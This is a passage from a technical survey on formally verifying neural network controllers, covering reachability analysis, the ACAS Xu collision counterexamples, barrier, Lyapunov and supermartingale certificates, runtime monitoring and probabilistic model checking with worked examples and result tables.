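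Minimising over the disturbances is hard when the formula contains a neural network, particularly if the policy acts on an uncertain estimate of the state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, avoid this by using a neural network verifier to bound the possible actions at each state and assuming the worst action within those bounds. This assumption can only lower V, so a positive value still means the state is safe.

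The method avoids wrapping error because it does not have to fit the reachable states into boxes or zonotopes, and Lin and colleagues argue that it can certify systems for which set-based methods are too conservative. However, solvers usually store V on a grid. With 100 points per variable, the car needs 10,000 values, a system with six state variables needs 10¹², and one with twelve needs 10²⁴. The solver also interpolates between grid points, so a strict proof has to account for the resulting numerical error.

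### Collisions in ACAS Xu

Closed-loop analysis changed the verdict on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance system whose networks are the standard test for single-decision verifiers. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that aircraft following the advisories would never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude. They made the favourable assumptions that sensors are perfect, turns are immediate and exact, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A failure under these conditions can't be attributed to sensor noise or a slow pilot, so it must come from the system itself.

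The analysis works backwards from the near-collisions and uses rounding to avoid inverting the networks. In the modified system, the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings are rounded to a grid before they reach a network. Any bounded region then contains a finite number of possible inputs, so the verifier can run the network on each one. For a known advisory, the equations of motion are linear and can be reversed exactly. The algorithm takes a piece of the unsafe set, computes where the aircraft were one second earlier, keeps the states in which the network would have issued the required advisory, and repeats. It stops when no states remain or when it reaches a separation of more than 60,760 feet, at which the system is not yet active.

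A coarse grid produced 1,267,200 pieces to check. The search usually found a path to a near-collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then ran the original networks from the same starting points, without rounding, and the near-collisions still occurred.

In one case, a slow aircraft turns as soon as a fast intruder comes into range but cannot get out of the way in time. In another, the intruder approaches from behind and the aircraft is already moving away from its path, but the system orders a turn back into it. A third encounter lasts 159 seconds, and a few seconds before the end the advisory switches from weak left to strong right as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These values mean the same direction but are far apart as network inputs, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the failure.

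Checking single decisions could not have ruled out these encounters. One standard property requires the network to order a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network can satisfy this property and still order the turn too late or reverse it a second later.

Random simulation found some of the failures. For encounters at a constant common altitude, Bak and Tran's simulations produced an average of 17 near-collisions per batch of 1.5 million runs. When the altitudes were converging, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. Simulation also missed the more surprising cases. In 150 million runs at a common altitude, the aircraft following the advisories never flew faster than 452 feet per second in a near-collision, but the backward search found a near-collision in which it flew at 882 feet per second.

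The proof succeeded for a narrower range of conditions, with the aircraft's own speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The algorithm checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no path to a near-collision. This proof applies to the version with rounded inputs, tests for collisions only once per second, and depends on the same ideal assumptions. The counterexamples are stronger evidence because they also occur in the original networks. At 964 feet per second, just below the proven range, the original system again had a near-collision.

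The backward method was also fast. An earlier forward analysis of a simpler version of the system, with both speeds fixed, took 227 processor-hours. Bak and Tran analysed the larger networks at the same fixed speeds in 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or about two processor-hours. The method requires few enough inputs to enumerate, so it would not extend to a policy that takes images.

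### What current tools can solve

ARCH-COMP, an annual "friendly competition" for tools that verify physical systems, has a category for neural network controllers. Its problems include cruise control, a pendulum, a quadrotor drone and a spacecraft that must limit its speed as it docks.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) tests a new tool, CLIPPER, on 12 problem instances from the 2025 competition, with 2 to 12 state variables and horizons of 10 to 50 steps. CLIPPER extends the methods behind alpha-beta-CROWN to the closed loop. It puts linear bounds around the nonlinear equations so it can propagate bounds through the dynamics and the network together on a graphics processor. It first computes a box around the reachable states at each step. If a box is too loose to decide the property, it unrolls the steps symbolically, and it can split the state at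 any step as well as at the start. On the two problems compared, splitting intermediate states gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the start into the same number of pieces.

CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 instances, CORA solved eight, and immrax solved seven. CROWN-Reach and the mixed-integer tools OvertPoly and OVERTVerify solved four each. Four of the 12 properties are false, and for those a tool only had to compute the reachable sets for the instance to count as solved. Of the eight true properties, CLIPPER proved six and CORA proved five.

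The table compares these results with CORA's from the 2026 competition, reported in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). TORA is a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight. "Set" means the tool computed reachable sets for a false property, and a dash means no result. The times in the last column come from different hardware, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

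| Instance | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA, same test | CORA, 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | proof, 0.5 s | proof, 60.4 s | proof, 3.2 s |
| TORA, stay in bounds | 4 | 20 | proof, 0.7 s | proof, 2.0 s | proof, 9.0 s |
| TORA, reach goal (sigmoid) | 4 | 10 | set, 0.3 s | set, 17.3 s | proof, 4.7 s |
| TORA, reach goal (tanh) | 4 | 10 | set, 0.1 s | set, 1.4 s | proof, 2.4 s |
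| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | proof, 79.1 s | proof, 13.3 s | proof, 8.0 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | set, 0.2 s | set, 0.7 s | proof, 4.1 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | set, 14.6 s | – | counterexample, 6.8 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | proof, 3.5 s | – | proof, 5.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | proof, 33.4 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | proof, 865.1 s | proof, 265.1 s | proof, 411.6 s |
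| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | proof, 105.5 s | proof, 7.4 s | proof, 2.3 s |

No tool in the CLIPPER test solved the quadrotor or the docking problem. CLIPPER was often the fastest, but CORA was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems. In those two problems, the vehicle's heading rotates the reachable set, which suits CORA's polynomial zonotopes better than CLIPPER's boxes. The mixed-integer tools could attempt only four instances. Seven of the other instances have controllers with sigmoid or tanh functions, which these tools cannot encode, and the airplane problem was too large. On the unicycle problem, OVERTVerify took four and a half hours, while CLIPPER took 79 seconds.

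Three properties are false in the CLIPPER test but proven in the competition, because the two used different dynamics. The competition systems move continuously between decisions. For the CLIPPER test, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the equations with forward Euler steps, which assume that the rate of change stays constant throughout a step. Without the small effect of the rotating weight, TORA's cart would swing on its spring with a constant amplitude, but Euler steps of 0.5 seconds multiply the amplitude by √1.25 each time, so it triples in ten steps. This growth helps explain why the cart misses its goal.

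The same arithmetic casts doubt on another row, "TORA, stay in bounds", for which the paper lists a step of one second. From the middle of the starting set, steps of that length would take the cart's position from 0.65 to 0, −1.33 and then about −2.7, outside the permitted range of −2 to 2. Several tools still reported a proof, which is inconsistent with the listed step. They may have used a shorter one.

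In the competition, CORA proved the quadrotor property in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach also proved it, after dividing the starting set into 1,024 pieces and computing for 58 minutes. JuliaReach proved it only for a starting set one hundredth as wide in each uncertain direction. The docking problem remained unsolved, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to its speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on position. Balancing a pole on a cart was also hard for most tools. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the ten-second horizon contains 500 decisions. CORA solved this problem only after shrinking the starting range of each variable to 40 per cent of its original width.

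The networks in the competition have fewer than 1,000 neurons and at most five hidden layers, making them far smaller than some networks that verifiers can analyse in isolation. In the CLIPPER test, most of the error that mattered came from the dynamics. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, but only seven could change sign in the first pass, and CLIPPER did not need to split a neuron on any of the 12 instances. Faster network verifiers alone would therefore not have helped much with these problems. Training can make verification faster. The competition included two navigation controllers, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other with a method that also accounts for uncertainty in the state. CORA verified the second about 180 times faster.

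### Why no method works for every system

All of these proofs cover a fixed time horizon. Over an unlimited horizon, reachability is undecidable for general hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with sudden switches, as a heating system with a thermostat does. This means no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether it ever reaches an unsafe state.

A neural network can also make reachability undecidable, even if the environment is trivial. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved this with an environment that returns the network's output as its next input. Their proof uses a two-counter machine, a simple computer that can only increase or decrease two whole numbers and test whether either is zero, but can still carry out any computation. They built a ReLU network that takes the current program line and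 the two counters as inputs and outputs their values after one instruction, so running the closed loop runs the program. Asking whether the loop ever reaches the "stop" line is therefore the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. The proof needs only six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting state.

The construction needs counters that can grow without limit. A controller on a real computer has finitely many states, so in principle a verifier could check them all, but there are usually far too many. The result also does not apply to bounded horizons. With linear dynamics and a ReLU network, a verifier can decide exactly what happens within 50 steps, given enough time.

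For some classes of dynamics, Schilling and Zimmermann show that the unlimited problem is semi-decidable. A program can check one step, then two, and so on, and eventually find any unsafe state that the system can reach. If the system is safe, the program may run forever. A particular system may still have a short proof that it is safe for all time, because undecidability only rules out a method that works for every system.

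## Certificates that prove safety for all time

The braking car has a short proof of this kind. Each second, its distance d becomes d − v and its speed v becomes min(v, d/4). The proof uses the region of states where d is above 0 and v is between 0 and d/2. From any state in this region, the car covers at most half its distance in the next second, so the new distance is at least d/2. The new speed is at most d/4, which is no more than half the new distance, so the next state is also in the region, as is every later one. All permitted starts are in the region, because 11 m/s is less than half of 40 m, and the region contains no collision states, so the car never hits the obstacle.

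Such a region is an inductive invariant. It contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and the system cannot leave it in one step. A proof about a single step therefore covers any number of steps, without computing the reachable set. The region may include states that never occur, such as 40 m at 20 m/s.

The safety property itself is usually not inductive. A car at 8 m and 10 m/s satisfies "the distance is above 0" but crashes one second later. The car never reaches that state, but a one-step check of "d above 0" cannot rule it out, so the region has to be smaller. A region that is too small also fails. If we require v ≤ 0.4d, a car at 10 m and 4 m/s moves to 6 m and 2.5 m/s, just above the new limit of 2.4 m/s. Among regions of the form v ≤ c·d, only c = 1/2 works for this car. The backward analysis gives the same number, because the lowest speed that causes a collision within k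 seconds falls towards d/2 as k grows.

### Barrier functions

To check an invariant by computer, engineers usually describe the region with a function B over the states. B is a barrier function if it meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state x
- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state x
- if B(x) ≥ 0, then B is also at least 0 at the next state

In continuous time there is no next state, so the third condition limits how fast B may fall. Li and colleagues write it as ∇B(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≥ −α·B(x), where π is the policy, f gives the rate at which the state changes, and α is a positive constant. The left side is the rate of change of B. B may fall quickly while it is large, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as B does, so B cannot become negative.

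For the car, B = d − 2v works. Its next value is d − v − 2·min(v, d/4), which is at least d − v − d/2 = d/2 − v, half the current value. B starts at 40 − 22 = 18 or more and loses at most half its value each second, so it always stays positive. Since the speed is never negative, the distance is positive whenever B is.

### Lyapunov functions

A barrier function proves that the system stays in a region. A Lyapunov function also proves that it settles at an equilibrium x*, for example a drone hovering at a fixed point. The function V must be 0 at x* and positive everywhere else, and each step must reduce it by at least a fixed share κ:

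V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

With κ = 0.1, V falls below 1 per cent of its initial value within 44 steps. If V is below some level ρ at every starting state and at least ρ at every unsafe state, the system never reaches an unsafe state, because V never rises.

Most controllers stabilise a system only from nearby states, so the decrease condition holds only in some region around x*. That region is usually curved, but alpha-beta-CROWN accepts only boxes. Li and colleagues therefore check that at every x in a surrounding box, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V decreases as required and the next state is still in the box. Without the requirement to stay in the box, the state could jump somewhere they haven't checked V. Requiring V to decrease throughout the box would be simpler, but Li and colleagues warn that this is likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists.

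The same approach can cover disturbances such as wind. Suppose a gust can add up to ν to V in one step. If ν ≤ κρ and V is currently at most ρ, then V is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ after the next step, so gusts can never push the system out of the region.

Close to the equilibrium, V(x) and V(next state) are both almost 0, and the difference between them becomes smaller than the error in the verifier's bounds. One remedy is to leave out a small neighbourhood and prove only that every trace enters it and stays there. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) instead analyses the neighbourhood separately, using a linear approximation of the system.

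### Supermartingales for random dynamics

In a random environment, an unlucky step may increase V even if the policy is good. A supermartingale only has to avoid rising on average. Let V be a function that is never negative and satisfies three conditions:

- at every state x that is not unsafe, the expected value of V at the next state is at most V(x)
- V(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state
- V(x) ≤ b at every starting state

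Then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most b.

The bound follows from freezing each trace at its first unsafe state. V stays constant once a trace is frozen, and its expected value does not rise before then, so the expected value after n steps is still at most b. Frozen traces have V ≥ 1 and the others have V ≥ 0, so the probability that a trace has been frozen by step n is at most the expected value of V, and therefore at most b. This holds for every n. As n grows, this probability approaches the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, which is therefore also at most b.

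A robot stands x metres from the edge of a cliff. Each second it moves one metre, away from the edge with probability 2/3 and towards it with probability 1/3. If V(x) = 2⁻ˣ, the expected value of V after the next move is (2/3)·2⁻ˣ⁻¹ + (1/3)·2⁻ˣ⁺¹ = 2⁻ˣ, so V does not rise on average. V is 1 at the edge and 1/1,024 at 10 m, so a robot that starts 10 m away has about a 0.1 per cent chance of ever falling. The bound can cover unlimited time because the robot tends to move away from the edge. If it faced the same nonzero risk of falling every second, a fall would eventually be certain, and any valid V would be at least 1 at the start.

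Some work scales V differently and states the result as a probability of success. For systems with continuous random motion, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses certificates that guarantee a probability of at least 1 − 1/β of reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states. A guarantee of 99.9 per cent needs β = 1,000.

Reinforcement learning already computes a function close to a supermartingale. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) study requirements such as "if the battery runs low again and again, the robot also returns to its charger again and again". The certificate for this requirement must fall on average by at least a fixed amount when the battery is low, and may rise on average only at the charger. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends at the charger, or in a state from which it will never again run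 low or return to the charger. The value function, which is the expected total discounted reward from each state, rises on average as the next reward gets closer. Subtracting it from its largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, gives a function that falls on average instead. Abate and colleagues prove that this function is a valid certificate if the policy meets the requirement with probability 1 and the expected time to the next reward has a fixed upper limit.

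The theorem also covers continuous states, but the experiments used a finite grid world, where Abate and colleagues could solve for the value function exactly. For a larger system, a neural network would only approximate it. The theorem assumes that the policy already meets the requirement, so a learned value function is only a candidate certificate until someone proves that it satisfies the conditions.

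### Training a certificate and searching for mistakes

We could guess a barrier function for the car, but few real systems are that simple, so researchers often train a second neural network as the certificate. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) does this for a spacecraft that docks with another. The certificate V must be at most β at the start and at least α at unsafe states, where α is larger than β. At every state outside the goal with V ≤ β, V must fall by at least ε in the next step. A trace from the start can't reach an unsafe state, because V would have to rise. It also can't stay outside the goal forever, because V has a lower limit and can't keep falling by ε.

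They obtained the certificate with a learner-verifier loop, also known as counterexample-guided synthesis:

1. Train a policy with ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Sample many states, compute the next state from each, and train the policy and V together to reduce a penalty for broken conditions. If x′ is the state after x, the penalty for the decrease condition is ReLU(ε + δ + V(x′) − V(x)), where δ is a small safety margin. It is 0 when V falls by at least ε + δ.
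3. When the penalty is 0 on all samples, use a network verifier to search for any state that breaks a condition.
4. If the verifier finds one, add nearby states to the training data and return to step 2. Mandal and colleagues added several states around each counterexample so that the networks would not merely memorise one point.
5. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, stop. The certificate is valid.

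Step 3 is necessary because a penalty of 0 covers only the sampled states. The loop may run forever, so users set a time limit. Step 2 changes the policy as well as V, so the final proof applies to the adjusted policy, which may behave differently from the one reinforcement learning produced.

*VeRecycle* (2025) describes counterexample-guided synthesis as the state of the art for certifying neural policies in random environments too.

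### Docking a spacecraft

The spacecraft has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. It weighs 12 kg, and its thrusters produce up to 1 newton in each direction. Its speed limit is 0.2 m/s plus a small allowance that grows with distance from the target. Before training any certificates, Mandal and colleagues simulated policies of different sizes 4,000 times each and found that larger networks were not reliably safer. A network with two layers of 32 neurons docked in every run but obeyed the speed limit in only 5 per cent of them. One with two layers of 64 docked and obeyed the limit in every run, but one with two layers of 200 obeyed it in only 92 per cent.

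The proof used small networks, with two layers of 20 neurons for the policy and two layers of 30 for the certificate. The loop ran five times for each starting area, with a limit of 12 hours per run. The standard method succeeded in one of 25 runs, with starting positions within 1 m of the target along each axis. A second version fixed V at a low value in the goal and a high value in the unsafe region, so the network had less to learn and the verifier had one fewer condition to check. This version worked for starting areas up to 3 m but never for 4 or 5 m.

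The largest gain came from dividing the task into stages. The first policy and certificate covered a small area around the target. The second policy only had to bring the spacecraft into that area, and each later policy only had to reach the area covered by the one before it. A simple rule switched between policies. Five stages covered starting positions up to 11 m away along each axis and took a little over 5.7 hours in total.

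No reachability tool proved the docking property in the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition, and *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) reports that reachability analysis gave no formal guarantee for a 2D docking problem. The comparison with the competition favours certificates, though, because the competing tools had to verify a fixed controller, while Mandal and colleagues could retrain their controller until the proof succeeded.

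Their proof also gives no useful upper bound on docking time. It requires V to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step, so a fall of 1 could take ten million steps. In the simulations, most of the networks docked in 50 to 60 steps on average.

### Where the dynamics enter the check

The conditions on starting and unsafe states involve only the certificate and the two given sets. The remaining condition compares the certificate's value at a state with its value at the next state, or with its rate of change, so the verifier must also bound the dynamics f. Alpha-beta-CROWN does this by combining the policy, the dynamics and the certificate into one formula. The formula may contain only operations that the verifier can bound, so it cannot call an external simulator.

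Step 2 of the loop needs the next state only for individual samples, so a simulator is enough. Step 3 needs more than a simulator because the verifier has to cover every state in a box. For a random system, the verifier must also bound an average over all possible next states, which requires knowing the probabilities of the random events.

Methods differ in how much information they require about the dynamics f. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, assume that f is a polynomial. Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, needs only lower and upper bounds on f and its derivatives over any box. He uses these bounds to prove that an inverted pendulum with a neural controller is contracting, which means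 that all its traces converge towards one another.

When the system's equations aren't available, a limit on how quickly the checked quantity can change may be enough to prove the decrease condition across a region. Suppose the condition holds at one state with a margin c, and the quantity changes by at most L per unit of distance. The condition then holds at every state within a distance c/L, so a sufficiently fine grid of simulator calls can cover the whole region. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, estimate that this takes about (L/c)ⁿ points for n state variables. With L/c = 100, that is 10,000 points for two variables and 10¹² for six. L has to come from knowledge of the system, not from the samples.

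Hu and colleagues call their dynamics unknown but assume that f is a weighted sum of known functions, and they use data to find the weights. For the car, we might know that the new distance is a·d + b·v without knowing a and b. The transitions from (40, 11) to 29 m and from (29, 10) to 19 m give two equations, 40a + 11b = 29 and 29a + 10b = 19, whose only solution is a = 1 and b = −1. The verifier can then use the resulting formula. If the true dynamics contained another term that did not affect these two measurements, such as friction close to the obstacle, the fit would still be perfect but the proof could be wrong.

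Another option is to train a network to imitate the dynamics. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark from the developers of alpha-beta-CROWN in which the policy, the Lyapunov function and the dynamics of a quadrotor drone are all neural networks. The dynamics network uses only ReLUs, so the verifier does not have to handle sines and cosines. A proof on this benchmark applies to the dynamics network, and extending it to the original equations would require a bound on the difference between the two.

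### When the search fails

If the search finds no certificate, the policy may still be safe. The certificate network may have been too small, the training may have stopped at a poor solution, or the verifier may have run out of time. For the braking car, a search through regions of the form v ≤ c·d that tried only c = 0.4 and c = 0.6 would find no certificate, although the car is safe. Similarly, a counterexample in step 3 refutes the proposed certificate but does not show that the policy ever fails.

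According to Detailleur and colleagues, deciding whether a closed loop is stable is NP-hard even when the network has a single neuron, so no fast method is likely to solve the problem in general. Hu and colleagues report that verification over an unbounded space is undecidable with functions such as sine or tanh, so their solver works only within a bounded region.

More state variables make both training and checking harder. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) points out that, as variables are added, the region from which a controller can stabilise the system shrinks towards zero as a share of the surrounding box, so random samples from the box almost always miss the region. A round region that touches all sides of its box fills 79 per cent of the box in two dimensions, 8 per cent in six and 0.03 per cent in twelve. The method therefore uses gradients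 to find useful training states and enlarges the box during training.

### Checking the certificate during operation

Henzinger and colleagues propose checking a certificate while the system runs, and only around the states that it is about to visit. A complete check covers the whole state space, most of which the system will never enter. Their monitor repeats the following steps:

1. Observe the current state.
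2. Compute an over-approximation of the states that the system could reach within a lookahead period. The monitor does not need the policy for this, only limits on the actions it can choose.
3. If this set contains no unsafe state, continue.
4. Otherwise, check the barrier conditions where the set crosses the boundary B = 0. The monitor checks one linear piece of the ReLU network at a time, which is quick, and then moves to its neighbours.
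5. If a condition fails, issue a warning, which can trigger a backup controller.

Each check must account for the system moving during the computation. Suppose the monitor observes the state every τ seconds and must always guarantee safety for the next h seconds, for example the time a vehicle needs to stop. A check may take up to τ seconds, and the system relies on its result for another τ seconds until the next one is ready. Each check therefore has to look 2τ + h seconds ahead. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor is sound if every check does this and finishes within τ seconds.

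The monitor was tested on one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a new control action every 0.1 seconds. The table compares the monitor's warnings on 323 simulated traces with a complete check of four certificate networks by a tool called SEEV.

| Certificate network | Complete check | Time | Traces with a warning, 4 s lookahead | Traces with a warning, 20 s lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
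| 2 layers of 8 | proof | 50 s | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 | proof | 253 s | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 | no result | over 2 h | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 | counterexample | 6 s | 5 | 181 |

The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 100 available. It found faults in the eight-layer certificate, on which SEEV had returned no result after two hours, but the paper's counts for that network at the longest lookahead leave 17 of the 323 traces unaccounted for. The monitor found more faults with longer lookaheads because they covered more of the state space. On many traces the satellite never came near the states where a faulty certificate fails, so such a certificate may still be good enough for part of a mission.

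This guarantee is weaker than a complete proof because nobody knows before launch whether the monitor will issue a warning, and a warning helps only if a backup controller can still bring the system to safety. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the backup may act too late when the system is already close to leaving the certified region. The monitor also needs a model of the satellite's motion to compute which states the satellite could reach.

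## Finite abstractions, probabilistic model checking and shields

A certificate reduces safety to a check of single steps, but it requires finding a suitable function first. A finite abstraction avoids this by dividing the states into a finite number of cells and listing, for each cell, the cells that the system might enter next. A program called a model checker can then search every path through the cells.

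### From states to cells

For the braking car, the distance d becomes d − v each second and the speed v becomes min(v, d/4). Suppose we divide distance into intervals of 4 m and speed into intervals of 2 m/s. One cell then contains all states with d from 28 up to 32 m and v from 8 up to 10 m/s. One second later, a car from this cell is between 18 and 24 m from the obstacle, and its speed has dropped to a quarter of its earlier distance, which is between 7 and 8 m/s. These states lie in two cells, both with speeds of 6 to 8 m/s, one with distances of 16 to 20 m and the other with distances of 20 to 24 m.

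The real car has exactly one next state from each state. From 28 m and 9 m/s it moves into the nearer cell, and from 31 m and 9 m/s into the farther one. The abstraction records only the car's current cell, so it must allow both moves from every state in that cell. This added uncertainty grows with each step. After another second the real car is less than 16 m away, but the abstraction also allows 16 to 20 m, because the farther cell contains slower states that the car never reaches.

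Because the number of cells is finite, the search for a path to an unsafe cell can cover unlimited time. As with any over-approximation, the extra moves can cause false alarms, but they cannot make the search miss a real danger.

No finite rectangular grid can prove that the car is safe for all time, however small its cells are. The car slows down as it approaches the obstacle, so it eventually enters the corner cell where distance and speed are both close to 0. This cell also contains states where the car's speed is greater than its distance from the obstacle, and from those states it crashes in the next second.

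A cell with a sloping side solves the problem. Predicate abstraction groups states by which conditions on a list they satisfy, and the resulting cells need not follow a grid. Suppose the conditions are that d is above 0 and that v is between 0 and d/2. Every starting state satisfies both, and so does every successor of a state that satisfies both, because this cell is the inductive invariant that already proved the car safe. This one cell is therefore enough, provided someone thinks of the right conditions.

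Policy predicate abstraction applies this idea to neural policies. For each action and each pair of cells, a solver looks for a state in the first cell where the network picks the action and the action leads to the second cell. If there is none, the abstraction leaves out the move. Each search is a neural network verification problem, and k questions can produce up to 2ᵏ cells, so the computation required can grow quickly.

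Grids also grow exponentially with the number of variables, as they do in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Ten intervals per variable give 100 cells for two variables and 10¹² for twelve, which would take a terabyte to store at one byte per cell. To limit this growth, called state explosion, researchers try to build only the cells that the system can reach and split them only where necessary. Bacci (2021), in *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared such an abstraction with a list of every state to three decimal places. He ended the comparison after six time steps because a longer list would have taken more than five hours to compute.

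### Bounding the probability of failure

Finite abstractions can also handle randomness. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) studied networks that control unreliable hardware. The networks balanced either a pendulum or a pole on a cart, and each action had a 20 per cent chance of being "sticky", meaning that the hardware carried it out twice.

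From a single known start, this problem is easy. Each step has two possible outcomes, so seven steps give at most 128 runs, and a computer can list them all. A continuous range of starts gives infinitely many runs, so Bacci and Parker's algorithm, MOSAIC, works with boxes of states:

1. Split each box until the network provably picks the same action everywhere in each piece.
2. Use interval arithmetic to compute where each piece goes if the hardware works normally and where it goes if the action sticks.
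3. Repeat with the new boxes until the time horizon.
4. Work backwards from the horizon to find the highest possible probability of failure for each box.

In step 4, a box that contains an unsafe state gets the value 1, and any other box at the horizon gets 0. For an earlier box, the model checker computes 0.8 times the value after a normal action plus 0.2 times the value after a sticky one. It does this for each piece of the box and keeps the largest result, because the real state could be in any of the pieces. Bacci and Parker prove that the computed probability is never lower than the true one.

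MOSAIC reached a horizon of seven steps on both tasks. The pendulum needed about 160,000 abstract states, or 225,000 after the algorithm further split the most uncertain starting regions, and took roughly 50 minutes. The cart and pole needed up to 75,000 states and 30 minutes. For part of the pendulum's starting region, the upper bound was 0, so no combination of sticky actions can cause a failure there within seven steps. But at the usual 0.02 seconds per step, seven steps cover only 0.14 seconds of balancing the pole.

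### Policies that choose at random

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Because these probabilities vary within a cell of the abstraction, Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used an interval Markov decision process, which sets a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each transition.

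To find these limits, the algorithm uses mixed-integer programming to compute the lowest and highest score the network can give each action in the cell. An action's probability cannot exceed its softmax value when that action has its highest score and all the others have their lowest. If the limits are too far apart, the algorithm samples 1,000 states from the cell to find a good place to split it.

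The model checker then has to find the worst probabilities within the limits. Suppose a cell has three possible successors:

- a crash, with a probability between 0 and 0.1
- a cell close to the obstacle, with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5
- a cell far from the obstacle, with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7

The chance of a later crash is at most 0.2 from the close cell and 0 from the far one. The model checker first gives each successor its lower limit, and these limits add up to 0.7. It then assigns the remaining 0.3 to the most dangerous successors first, which gives the crash 0.1 in total, the close cell 0.4 and the far cell 0.5. The worst-case probability is therefore 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.18. The upper limits can't all apply at once because they add up to 1.3, and using them would overestimate the worst case as 0.2. The model checker repeats this calculation for every cell and every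 step of the horizon.

Bacci and Parker tested the method on three tasks: keeping a ball bouncing with a paddle, keeping a car from hitting the car in front, and balancing a pendulum. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The table shows some of the results. "Widest interval" is the largest gap between the two limits that the algorithm accepted without splitting the cell. Merging means treating a new cell as part of an earlier one that contains it, which saves time but adds uncertainty.

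| Task | Steps | Cell shape | Widest interval | Merging | Bound on failure probability | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, small starting region | 20 | rectangle | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | rectangle | 0.1 | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | rectangle | 0.1 | no | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | octagon | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 33 |
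| Cruise control | 7 | rectangle | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagon | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | rectangle | 0.5 | yes | 0.057 | 71 |

The bound depends heavily on the abstraction. For the ball's large starting region, merged rectangles give a bound of 63 per cent, but using octagons proves that the same policy never fails within the 20 steps. A high bound is therefore weak evidence that a policy is dangerous. Octagons help because their diagonal sides can follow a relationship between two variables, as the sloping cell does for the braking car.

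The low bound for cruise control also depends on the short horizon. In one permitted start, the car is 3 m behind the leader and 4 m/s faster. Its brakes can slow it by only 1 m/s each second, so it would need a gap of at least 8 m to match the leader's speed without a collision. Over a long enough horizon, no policy could prevent a collision from that start. Most of the horizons in the table are the longest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours.

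### Building only the states that the policy visits

When the environment is already finite, a verifier can avoid analysing the network's weights. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) start at the initial state and run the network to get its action probabilities. They add every state that could follow, then do the same for each new state until no more appear. If the policy goes up with probability 0.3 and going up leads to state B with probability 0.2, the chance of moving to B this way is 0.06. The finished model is a Markov chain, in which every move has a fixed probability. The model checker Storm can then compute the chance of any event of interest.

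The method only runs the network, so the network's size hardly matters. One of the policies had two layers of 1,024 neurons. The table compares three ways of building the model. The first keeps only the policy's most likely action in each state, the second keeps every action the policy might take, and the third allows every action in the environment, regardless of the policy. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a road. In Crazy Climber, a climber dodges falling objects, and in Avoidance, an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid.

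| Question | Most likely action only | All the policy's actions | Environment without the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: does the chicken get across? | 123 states, 0.7, 2.5 s | 496 states, 0.7, 11 s | 496 states, 1.0, 0.06 s |
| Crazy Climber: is there ever a collision? | 8,192 states, 0.0, 146 s | 40,960 states, 1.0, 1,313 s | 40,960 states, 1.0, 0.4 s |
| Avoidance: is there a collision within 100 steps? | 625 states, 0.84, 1.5 s | 15,625 states, 0.84, 1,325 s | 15,625 states, 1.0, 2.0 s |

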